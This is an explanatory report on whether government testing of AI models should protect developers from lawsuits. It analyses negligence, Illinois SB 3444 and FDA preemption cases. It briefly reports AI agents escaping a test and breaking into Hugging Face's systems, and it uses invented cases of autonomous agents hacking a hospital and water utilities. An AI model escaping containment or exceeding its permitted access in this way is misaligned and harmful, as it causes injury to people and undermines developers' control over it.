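# Whether government AI safety testing should protect developers from liability

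## What does it mean to protect an AI developer from liability?

Government bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States test some advanced AI models before their developers release them. Some lawmakers and companies have proposed that developers who cooperate with such testing, or meet similar conditions, should be harder to sue when a model causes harm. Any rule that blocks, limits or weakens a claim for damages is a form of liability protection.

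Three agencies matter to the dispute. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities but has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hold a model back. Its American counterpart is a centre in the Commerce Department, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a regulator, and a company generally needs its approval to sell a new drug or a high-risk medical device. That approval sometimes stops an injured patient from suing, which is why people who want protection for AI developers point to the FDA.

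### An invented case

Suppose a government agency tests a new model for hacking ability, and the developer then releases it. A debt-collection firm uses the model to build an agent, a system that can act by itself across websites and computer networks, and has it look for people who owe money. While searching for an address, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and corrupts some records. A nurse relies on one of the corrupted records and gives a patient a drug she is allergic to. The patient dies, and her family sues the developer.

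The family's main claim would probably be negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. They would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, that this caused her death, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates. The standard of care is the level of care the court requires of the developer.

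In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for how much care is reasonable. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose another month of testing would have cost the developer 2 million dollars and removed a 1 in 100 chance of a 500 million dollar loss. The expected loss is 5 million dollars, more than the cost of the month, so skipping it was negligent. No court will have numbers this clean for an AI model, but a government test could still affect the judgment, because a reassuring result gives the developer a reason to think that P was small.

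The family could also sue under product liability, the rules that make a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product. Part of product liability is strict, meaning that the claimant need not show that anyone was careless. If a bottle leaves the factory with a crack and explodes, the bottler pays, however good its inspections were. Someone suing over an AI model would more often argue that its design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. In design cases, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which involves much of the same inquiry as negligence. It is also uncertain whether a US court would treat a model as a product. In the European Union, a directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway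 AI* (2026).

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If Calo is right, most American cases will depend on how careful the developer was, and a government test is directly relevant to that question.

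If some rule bars the family's claim, they bear whatever loss insurance and public benefits don't cover, unless they can recover from someone else. The debt collector may have few assets. In a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, Mackenzie Arnold raised this problem for deliberate misuse, where victims go uncompensated if the only people they can sue are small, hostile actors with limited funds. The same happens if the only defendant is a careless firm with no money. Protection also changes the developer's calculation before release. In Hand's terms, L now falls on other people, so the extra month of testing looks like an expense with no financial benefit to the developer.

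### What a government test could do to the family's claim

The agency's test could affect the lawsuit in any of six ways, running roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. It could have no effect. The judge might keep the test out of the trial as irrelevant, for example because the agency examined an earlier version of the model.
2. It could be some evidence of care. The jury hears that the developer submitted the model and what the agency found, and weighs this with everything else. Evidence of this kind can hurt the developer too: if the agency had warned that the model could break into hospital networks, the family's lawyers would want the jury to know. US courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation this way, as relevant but not decisive.
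3. It could set a floor of care, a minimum. Falling below the floor counts against a developer, but meeting it does not prove that enough was done. A developer that refused the test, or ignored a bad result, would be in trouble. One that came through it well would still have to answer the argument that a reasonable developer would have gone further.
4. It could create a rebuttable presumption. The court starts from the assumption that the developer took reasonable care, and the family has to overturn it with evidence.
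5. It could trigger a cap on damages. The family can win, but only up to a limit. If the jury puts their loss at 8 million dollars and the cap is 1 million, they bear the other 7 million. Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents in this way in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.
6. It could bring full immunity. The judge dismisses the claim, probably before the developer has to hand over any internal documents. Even very broad immunities tend to have exceptions. The one that Congress gave to makers of pandemic vaccines, for instance, does not cover wilful misconduct.

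This order is approximate. A floor gives a developer little or no more protection than ordinary evidence does, and it mainly helps claimants when a developer falls below it. A cap may protect a developer more or less than a presumption, depending on the size of the cap and the strength of the family's evidence.

How much a rebuttable presumption protects a developer depends largely on what the bill accepts as a rebuttal. In a negligence case the family already has to prove that the developer was careless, so telling the jury to assume reasonable care until the family proves otherwise may add very little. The presumption adds a lot if the statute also demands stronger proof than usual, or accepts only certain kinds of proof. Texas has a more substantial presumption, which protects a manufacturer whose product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm. A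 claimant can defeat it by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

### Three legal routes to protection

The stronger effects need a legal basis, which an agency cannot create just by running a test. There are three main possible bases.

The most direct form of protection is a statute granting a safe harbour, which shields those who meet stated conditions from liability. A legislature could require a developer to submit its model for testing, publish a safety plan and report incidents, in return for protection ranging from a presumption in its favour to immunity. Wright's *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (2026) notes that legislators have already drafted bills that would protect developers, including an Illinois bill on "critical harms" that OpenAI supported. Safe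 harbours can also protect independent researchers who evaluate AI systems. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that a number of respondents wanted this when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability. Some doubted that companies should be protected from liability for harms their systems cause, but few respondents addressed the subject.

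A compliance defence is the argument that a defendant who met the government's requirements should not be liable. A developer can raise it in court without any new statute, although American courts usually treat compliance only as evidence. The more basic problem for AI testing is that a voluntary test contains no requirement to meet. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, for example, a producer escapes liability for a defect attributable to compliance with a legal requirement. The law does not require a developer to give its model to UK AISI for testing, and the agency's test does not cause the defect.

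Preemption is the US rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the state negligence and product liability law that governs most claims for damages. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. A court can also infer preemption if a company could not obey both its federal and state duties, or if the state duty would obstruct Congress's purpose. FDA approval has preemptive force for some products but not others. A voluntary CAISI evaluation gives a court much weaker grounds for finding preemption, since the centre issues no order that a jury's verdict could contradict. Preemption can be harsher on plaintiffs than a safe harbour, because Congress can remove their state claim without creating a federal one to replace it.

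In March 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against developers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Negligence law is clearly generally applicable, so the family's claim looks safe from preemption. But the administration also wanted to stop states penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, as PBS News reported in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, and the law firm Alston & Bird found it unclear how far that clause reaches. If a court decided that the debt collector had broken the law and that damages count as a penalty, the developer might escape liability.

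### The law in late 2026

By September the administration was describing liability as its main tool for AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Wright reported. A few days later Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies. He was also asked about an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent said the incident was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, likewise argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

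Bessent may have been rejecting only an antitrust waiver. He testified three days after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the leading companies could discuss safety together. This exemption from competition law would not affect a bereaved family's negligence claim. Still, Bessent's words were broad enough to cover protection from damages too, and they are in tension with the March proposals, in which the White House had warned against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, as Digital Health Insights reported.

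The administration's position on enforcement has also changed. On October 9 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences. On November 12 task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more of them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, called this a turnaround, which it is for agencies. But the recommendation concerned only action by regulators, so the family in the invented case could still sue.

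It is unclear whether they would win. Eastland found in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage by doing something it wasn't meant to do, or on how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. Both questions arise in the hospital case, where the developer would blame the debt collector and the debt collector would reply that it never asked for a break-in.

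Criminal law may not help much either. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acts alone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might therefore do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave nobody liable under current law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The family is somewhat better placed than a prosecutor, because negligence does not require intent. They also may not need to explain how the model works internally. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. An agent breaking into a hospital might support a similar inference, but nobody can be sure until a court has considered the question.

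Courts will have opportunities to rule on this, since OpenAI alone faced about a dozen lawsuits over alleged harms from ChatGPT by August 2026. Congress could also act first. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even when they had taken reasonable care. Under a rule like that, a good result in a government test would do little to protect the developer in the hospital case, because the family would no longer have to prove carelessness.

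## Who has proposed protection for developers whose models are tested?

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, a bill that would have given AI developers immunity from certain lawsuits. One way for a developer to qualify was to sign an agreement letting a federal agency test its models. A developer could have earned the immunity without any agency completing a test. OpenAI backed the bill, according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). It did not become law.

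### What SB 3444 covered

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A model is frontier if training it took more than 10^26 computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

The immunity covers only "critical harms". The model must have caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

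The family in the hospital case would have kept their claim because only one patient died. A bank that lost $2 billion to thieves using a model would also have kept its claim, because humans directed the model through each step of the robbery.

For critical harms, section 10(a) sets three conditions. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model. It must also have published a transparency report at release that summarised its test results and what it did about any risks it found.

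Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A negligent developer may have missed a risk that a reasonable developer would have noticed, and the bill would protect that developer completely. It would also block strict liability claims.

The requirements for the two documents are not very strict. The protocol has to summarise the developer's tests, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous, its safeguards, its security and its plans for monitoring the model after release. But the developer chooses the tests and the thresholds, and the bill sets no minimum for either. A developer that promised weak tests and then ran them would have followed its protocol. It could also stop the promised monitoring the day after release, since the bill requires developers to follow the protocol only before release, though a court might consider that reckless.

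A developer can also skip both documents for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it has already evaluated. Section 25 treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California already had a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, so a company that followed it could have argued that it qualified for immunity in Illinois, even though California does not grant that immunity.

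### The agreement with a federal agency

Under Section 10(b), the testing provision, a developer that has produced a protocol similar to the one the bill describes is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)" if it agrees to follow the European Union's requirements under Article 56 of its AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models. An agreement with a US federal agency has the same effect if it gives the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, facilitates evaluations of risks such as cyber and biological risks, and allows the government to release information about evaluations of models that are already public.

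These terms do not require the agency to start a test, finish one or reach a favourable conclusion. The developer does not have to wait for the results or fix what the agency finds, and the agency does not need to have examined the model that causes the harm. The developer must file a certificate with the state attorney general confirming that the agreement exists. A false certificate would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty for that and does not expressly remove the immunity.

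CAISI already worked through voluntary agreements, so a developer that had one might have needed to change little except the terms on publishing results. The federal route may even have been easier than the ordinary one, because section 10(a) requires a developer to publish its protocol and adhere to it, whereas section 10(b) refers only to a protocol the developer has "produced". A court might decide that producing one "in a manner substantially similar" to the bill includes publishing it, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

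The bill is also unclear about recklessness. Subsection (a) contains both the publication duties and the condition that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. If a federal agreement means that the developer has complied with all of subsection (a), its lawyers could argue that the agreement also rules out a finding of recklessness. The text gives this argument some support, because the drafters referred to the whole subsection here, but to "paragraphs (1) and (2)" elsewhere in the same section when they meant only the publication duties.

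A court would probably reject that argument. People comply with duties, and it is odd to speak of complying with a fact about one's own past state of mind. Illinois courts also tend to read a statute narrowly when it takes away an established right to sue, and they would hesitate to conclude that legislators meant to protect a company that had caused mass deaths on purpose. The official synopsis, in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026), does not settle the matter, because it lists the bar on reckless harm and the publication duties together and then provides that an agreement counts as compliance with "these requirements". Legislators could have removed the doubt by changing "subsection (a)" to "paragraphs (1) and (2) of subsection (a)".

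### Running a developer through the bill

Suppose a developer called Merrow spends $150 million on computing to train a model. In March it writes a protocol, signs an agreement with CAISI and files its certificate. In April CAISI's biologists begin their tests, but nobody has time to test the model's hacking ability. Merrow releases the model on May 1. In July agents running on the model, with nobody directing them, break into the control systems of several water utilities and wreck the pumps. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to $1.4 billion.

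An engineer at Merrow had proposed a $3 million test that would have removed a 1 in 100 chance of this happening. The expected loss was $14 million, so under Hand's formula Merrow was negligent to skip the test. Its managers honestly but wrongly believed the risk was negligible, so they were probably not reckless.

The utilities would have a strong case under ordinary negligence law, but they would get nothing from Merrow under SB 3444, even though the test was unfinished. This is because the damage exceeds $1 billion, the agents acted alone, and a person who did the same would have committed a crime.

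Suppose the damage had been $900 million. Because that is below the $1 billion threshold, Merrow would have no immunity and could owe the full amount, more than it would pay for the larger disaster. In a case near the threshold, the utilities' lawyers would have to argue that their clients had lost less than $1 billion, while Merrow's lawyers argued that its model had done more damage than that. A cap on damages would protect developers from the largest claims, which a supporter of the bill could argue are the only ones that threaten to bankrupt them, without letting liability fall to zero.

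Suppose instead that CAISI finished its testing and warned Merrow a week before release that the model had broken into a simulated water utility, but Merrow released it unchanged. The utilities would have good evidence of recklessness, and their case would depend on whether the court thought the agreement had settled that question. Merrow had already secured immunity by signing, so the test result could have destroyed that protection but would have added little to it. A developer in Merrow's position would therefore have a reason to sign early and release the model before the agency reported.

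### What other proposals require

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Senate, 2025), which would make a developer immune from liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, used the product to serve a client. The immunity would depend on disclosure, not testing.

In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, a technical document describing the product's training data, evaluations, performance and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters during training. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. SB 3444 is looser, allowing "appropriate redactions" for security,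 trade secrets and proprietary information. Lummis's bill also explicitly excludes recklessness from immunity. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm caused by the missing update.

This depends on the professional being able to catch the model's mistakes. A doctor who gets a wrong dose from a model has the training to notice, and the patient can still sue the doctor. But the bill would not apply to the hospital case, because the debt collector was not serving the patient as a professional and the nurse never used the model. The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

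California's SB 813 would originally have let a company volunteer for certification by a private body, which would check that the company met a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. A certified company would then get protection from "certain levels of legal risk", as Axios' *Bill spotlight* put it. Unlike SB 3444, this plan required someone to judge the company's conduct before the protection began. Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, promoted the plan, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who supports certification, helped to devise it.

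SB 813 stalled in 2025. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios that a revised version would change the type of legal protection and that similar bills would follow in other states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as creating a state framework to certify independent AI evaluators. The roundup mentions no legal protection for companies those evaluators approve, so the protection originally proposed may not have survived. Any that did would reward private certification, not a government test.

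OpenAI has also proposed compulsory government testing for the most capable models, in a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, these models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

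Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests giving the agency a limited extension. Still, the blueprint goes further than SB 3444, under which an agreement was enough even if no evaluation took place. Anthropic published a framework eight days later that went further still, proposing that the government be able to block or reverse a release.

OpenAI wrote that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and should not include "blanket safe harbors". This is hard to reconcile with SB 3444, which would have removed most liability for severe harms. OpenAI could answer that conditional immunity isn't a blanket safe harbor. On that reading, the blueprint would allow quite generous protection. Khan calls OpenAI's position "a stance rather than a standard", because it leaves open how careful a developer must be, who may sue,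 and whether compliance would be a safe harbour or only evidence of care.

The blueprint could also protect developers through preemption. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan warns that courts will have to define that phrase if Congress doesn't. If courts decided that a negligence verdict regulates those risks, developers would be protected even without a safe harbour in the statute.

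### What happened to the proposals

SB 3444 has stalled in the Illinois Senate, which sent it to committee, moved the committee's deadline three times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly lists no vote on it. Legislators could still revive the bill before their term ends in January 2027, but that is unlikely.

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. According to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, and undergo an independent audit every year. These duties begin on January 1, 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the House passed it unanimously. Dougherty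 does not describe any protection from lawsuits in return for these duties.

The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company like Merrow, these penalties are small next to a $1.4 billion claim, so private lawsuits would remain the larger financial threat.

The audits share a weakness with the protocols in SB 3444. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the law, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a developer is following its own framework. A developer could follow its framework and still release something dangerous. A clean audit might be useful evidence in a negligence case, but it would be poor grounds for immunity.

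When Representative Juan Vargas asked about AI safety at the September 15 hearing, Treasury Secretary Bessent replied that the government should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". Bracken reports that Bessent then urged members of both houses not to consider one.

It is doubtful that the labs were asking for protection from liability. Amodei had requested only an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits Bessent's description better, but OpenAI had since published a blueprint that opposed blanket safe harbours. Pringle reported that Bessent repeated the charge on CNBC the following week, imagining labs that announce a 10% chance of extinction and then ask to be freed from liability. Bessent did not discuss protection conditional on government testing in these remarks, which do not bind Congress or the courts. Still, anyone who wanted such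 protection would have to persuade an administration whose Treasury secretary had told Congress to refuse liability protection.

### The November advice to regulators

The White House task force gave its advice on cyber incidents at a closed meeting on November 12, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the report, an official who asked not to be named said the task force had told agencies that their old standards for acting against companies after a cyber incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

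Accounts differ on who would benefit. The Chinese report describes an incentive for AI companies, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, described relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. In the think tank's account, as summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), agencies would give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted operators of critical infrastructure to have stronger protection from punitive action by regulators. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, likewise refers to operators in banking, energy and emergency services, and describes possible approaches under discussion rather than an adopted rule.

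If the last two accounts are right, the hospital itself might have the most to gain in the hospital case, because it could report the break-in with less fear of a fine for weak security. In any case, the advice does not affect the family's own claim, and they might be able to use an incident report as evidence unless some other rule kept it confidential. The advice does not depend on whether a government body had tested the model.

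### Is any such protection in force?

As of early December 2026, no statute in force in the United States or the United Kingdom appears to protect a developer from claims for damages because a government agency tested its model. Texas's AI statute comes fairly close. It gives some companies a defence if they discover their own violations through testing, including adversarial testing, but only against penalties that the state attorney general seeks.

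The nearest federal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for certain kinds of network monitoring and for sharing data about cyberthreats with one another or with the government. The act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the developer in the hospital case shared technical traces of the attack in the way the act allows, the family could not sue it for sharing them, but they could still sue it over the break-in.

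## When does FDA approval block a lawsuit?

FDA-approved drugs are an odd model for protecting AI developers, because a patient injured by a brand-name prescription drug can generally sue the manufacturer despite the approval. Makers of high-risk medical devices are much better protected, because Congress wrote a clause that displaces state law. Makers of generic drugs are too, because federal law forbids them to make the changes that a state court would demand.

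### How the FDA approves a drug

A company begins with laboratory tests, usually including tests on animals, to find out how toxic a compound is and what dose people might tolerate. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the trials can start.

Clinical trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows what side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients with the disease take the drug, which gives the company its first real evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

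The company then files a new drug application containing the trial results, a description of how it makes the drug, and the exact text of the proposed label. The label is the full set of instructions and warnings for doctors, which can run to dozens of pages. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians examine the data, and the agency may consult outside experts. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review, and on a priority application within six. It can approve the drug with that exact label or send a letter explaining what is wrong with the application.

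Under a 1938 statute, the FDA had to show that a drug was harmful to keep it off the market, and if the agency did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling it. (OpenAI's 2026 blueprint has a similar rule for missed deadlines.) Congress shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers in 1962, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A manufacturer now has to show that a drug is safe when used as the label directs and provide "substantial evidence" that it works.

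After approval, the company must still report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them and keep its warnings up to date. The FDA can require further studies, restrict how doctors use the drug or withdraw its approval. Since 2007 it has also been able to order label changes.

### Devices and the 1,200-hour review

Congress gave the FDA control over new medical devices in 1976, after thousands of claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. The riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, are supposed to go through premarket approval. But a manufacturer can often avoid this by getting 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one that did not need approval.

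The 1976 statute also bars states from imposing on a device any safety "requirement" that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. Congress did not say whether an ordinary negligence claim counts as a requirement, and the Supreme Court has had to rule on the question twice.

Lora Lohr, whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had given the lead 510(k) clearance in 1982, within two months of being notified that Medtronic wanted to sell it. Lohr sued for negligence and strict liability, and Medtronic argued that the 1976 clause barred both claims.

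The Court let the case go ahead. It noted that FDA staff spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) notification, compared with 1,200 hours on a premarket approval. These figures came from a 1987 congressional hearing, so they don't show the FDA's current workload. The Court was also concerned that a 510(k) review compares a new device with an old one, so if the old one is dangerous, the new one may be just as dangerous and still pass. Nobody at the FDA had formally reviewed the design of Lohr's lead for safety, and spending 1,200 hours on the same comparison wouldn't have changed that.

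The FDA warned Medtronic in its clearance letter that the decision did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that it would be unlawful for the company to suggest otherwise.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A Medtronic balloon catheter burst while Charles Riegel's doctor was using it to widen one of Riegel's coronary arteries. Riegel went on life support and had emergency bypass surgery. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as his, or inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure, and the doctor had inflated it to ten. Riegel and his wife argued that Medtronic had designed, labelled and manufactured the catheter badly.

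This catheter had gone through premarket approval, and the Court held, by eight votes to one, that the clause barred the claims. The FDA had found a reasonable assurance that the catheter was safe and effective, and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as its application described. A jury verdict that the design was negligent would mean that New York law required a different design, and the clause forbids states from adding such a requirement to the federal one.

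Justice Antonin Scalia also argued that the FDA is better placed than a jury to weigh a device's benefits against its risks. Suppose a new catheter saves 100 patients a year who would have died with the older model, but kills 5 by bursting. The FDA has to count both groups because the statute requires it to weigh benefits against risks. A jury hears from the family of one of the 5 patients who died, but not from the 100 who were saved.

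Scalia's worry is reasonable, but it proves less than he suggested. Under Hand's formula, losing the 100 would be part of the burden of switching to a different design, and the manufacturer's lawyers can tell the jury so. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted for Medtronic because of the statute's wording, wrote that Scalia's point was the Court's policy argument, not one Congress had made. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, thought Congress wanted to stop states from running their own approval systems, as California had begun to do. She found no sign that anyone in 1976 had meant to take away patients' claims, even though Congress knew about the Dalkon Shield lawsuits.

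Under *Riegel*, a state can still allow claims that a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, because the state duty then "parallels" the federal one and adds nothing to it. If Medtronic had made the catheter's wall thinner than the approved specification, Riegel could have sued over that. This exception does not help a patient whose device met its specification but was dangerous anyway.

In 2005 the FDA gave premarket approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through 510(k). So even for medical devices, the field where approval blocks the most lawsuits, almost all new products reached the market through a process that doesn't block design claims like Lohr's.

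### Why Diana Levine could sue

In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein using a method called IV-push. Some of the drug got into an artery, where Phenergan causes gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm.

The staff could have given the drug through a drip, which almost eliminates this risk. Phenergan's label warned about gangrene and amputation, but not specifically about IV-push. A jury found Wyeth negligent and set damages at $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for an earlier settlement with the clinic. Wyeth's defense was that the FDA had approved the label.

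Wyeth lost by six votes to three. It first argued that it could not have obeyed both Vermont law and the FDA. But an FDA regulation allows a manufacturer to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have added the warning on its own. The FDA might have rejected the change later, but the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear evidence" that the agency would have, and Wyeth had none. The lower courts had found that neither the company nor the agency gave more than passing attention to the choice between IV-push and a drip, despite at least 20 earlier amputations.

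Wyeth's correspondence with the FDA gave it some support. It had submitted a revised warning in 1988, and in 1996 the agency told it to keep the existing text. But the Vermont courts found that the revised warning was no stronger than the existing one, and the US government conceded that the FDA had apparently rejected it because of its formatting.

Second, Wyeth argued that juries would obstruct Congress's purpose if they could second-guess an expert agency. The Court found little evidence that Congress had this purpose. Congress had never written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, although it wrote one for medical devices in 1976 and knew that patients were suing drug companies. It had also never given injured patients a federal claim for damages, presumably because they could already sue under state law.

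The FDA took Wyeth's side. In 2006 it had published a statement saying that lawsuits like Levine's threatened its work. The Court did not defer to this statement, because the FDA had not asked for public comments on the question and had abandoned its long-held position without explaining why. Courts would probably treat a similar announcement by an AI testing agency the same way.

According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Bolsters Warning On Phenergan Labeling At Urging Of Plaintiff's Attorney*, the FDA required a stronger warning on Phenergan after the ruling, partly because a plaintiff's lawyer urged it to. The drug had been on the market for more than 50 years. Here, a lawsuit drew attention to a risk that the FDA had neglected in its review.

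### Generic drugs

Levine won largely because Wyeth could have changed its label. Generic drug manufacturers can't change theirs, because federal law requires a generic to carry the same label as the brand-name drug it copies.

The plaintiffs in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, took generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. They argued that the label should have given a stronger warning, and evidence suggested that up to 29% of long-term users developed the condition. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. State law may have required a better label, but federal law prohibited the manufacturers from changing it on their own. The manufacturers could have asked the FDA to change the label for everyone, but the Court held that federal law still blocked the claims.

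*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain, and a rare reaction destroyed the skin on more than 60% of her body and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million. The Court, again split five to four, held that federal law barred the claim because Mutual could not change the drug's composition or its label. It rejected the argument that Mutual could have obeyed both federal and state law by no longer selling the drug.

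A patient's rights may therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispenses a brand-name drug or a generic. If Levine's clinic had used a generic version of Phenergan, she would probably have lost. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the *Mensing* opinion, admitted that from the patients' point of view the difference "makes little sense", but he thought the statutes required it. Generics now account for roughly nine in ten US prescriptions, so this protection covers most of the drugs Americans take.

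### When the FDA has refused a warning

A brand-name manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the FDA would have rejected the warning that the plaintiffs say was missing. The Supreme Court explained what the manufacturer has to prove in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 patients claimed that Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug, had caused unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 for permission to add a warning about fractures. The FDA refused in 2009, but by 2011 it had decided to require one.

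Merck argued that the FDA's refusal blocked the lawsuits. The patients replied that Merck's proposed warning referred to "stress fractures", which are usually minor, when the fractures in question were often complete breaks. They said the FDA had rejected the proposal because it was badly written, and would have accepted an accurate one.

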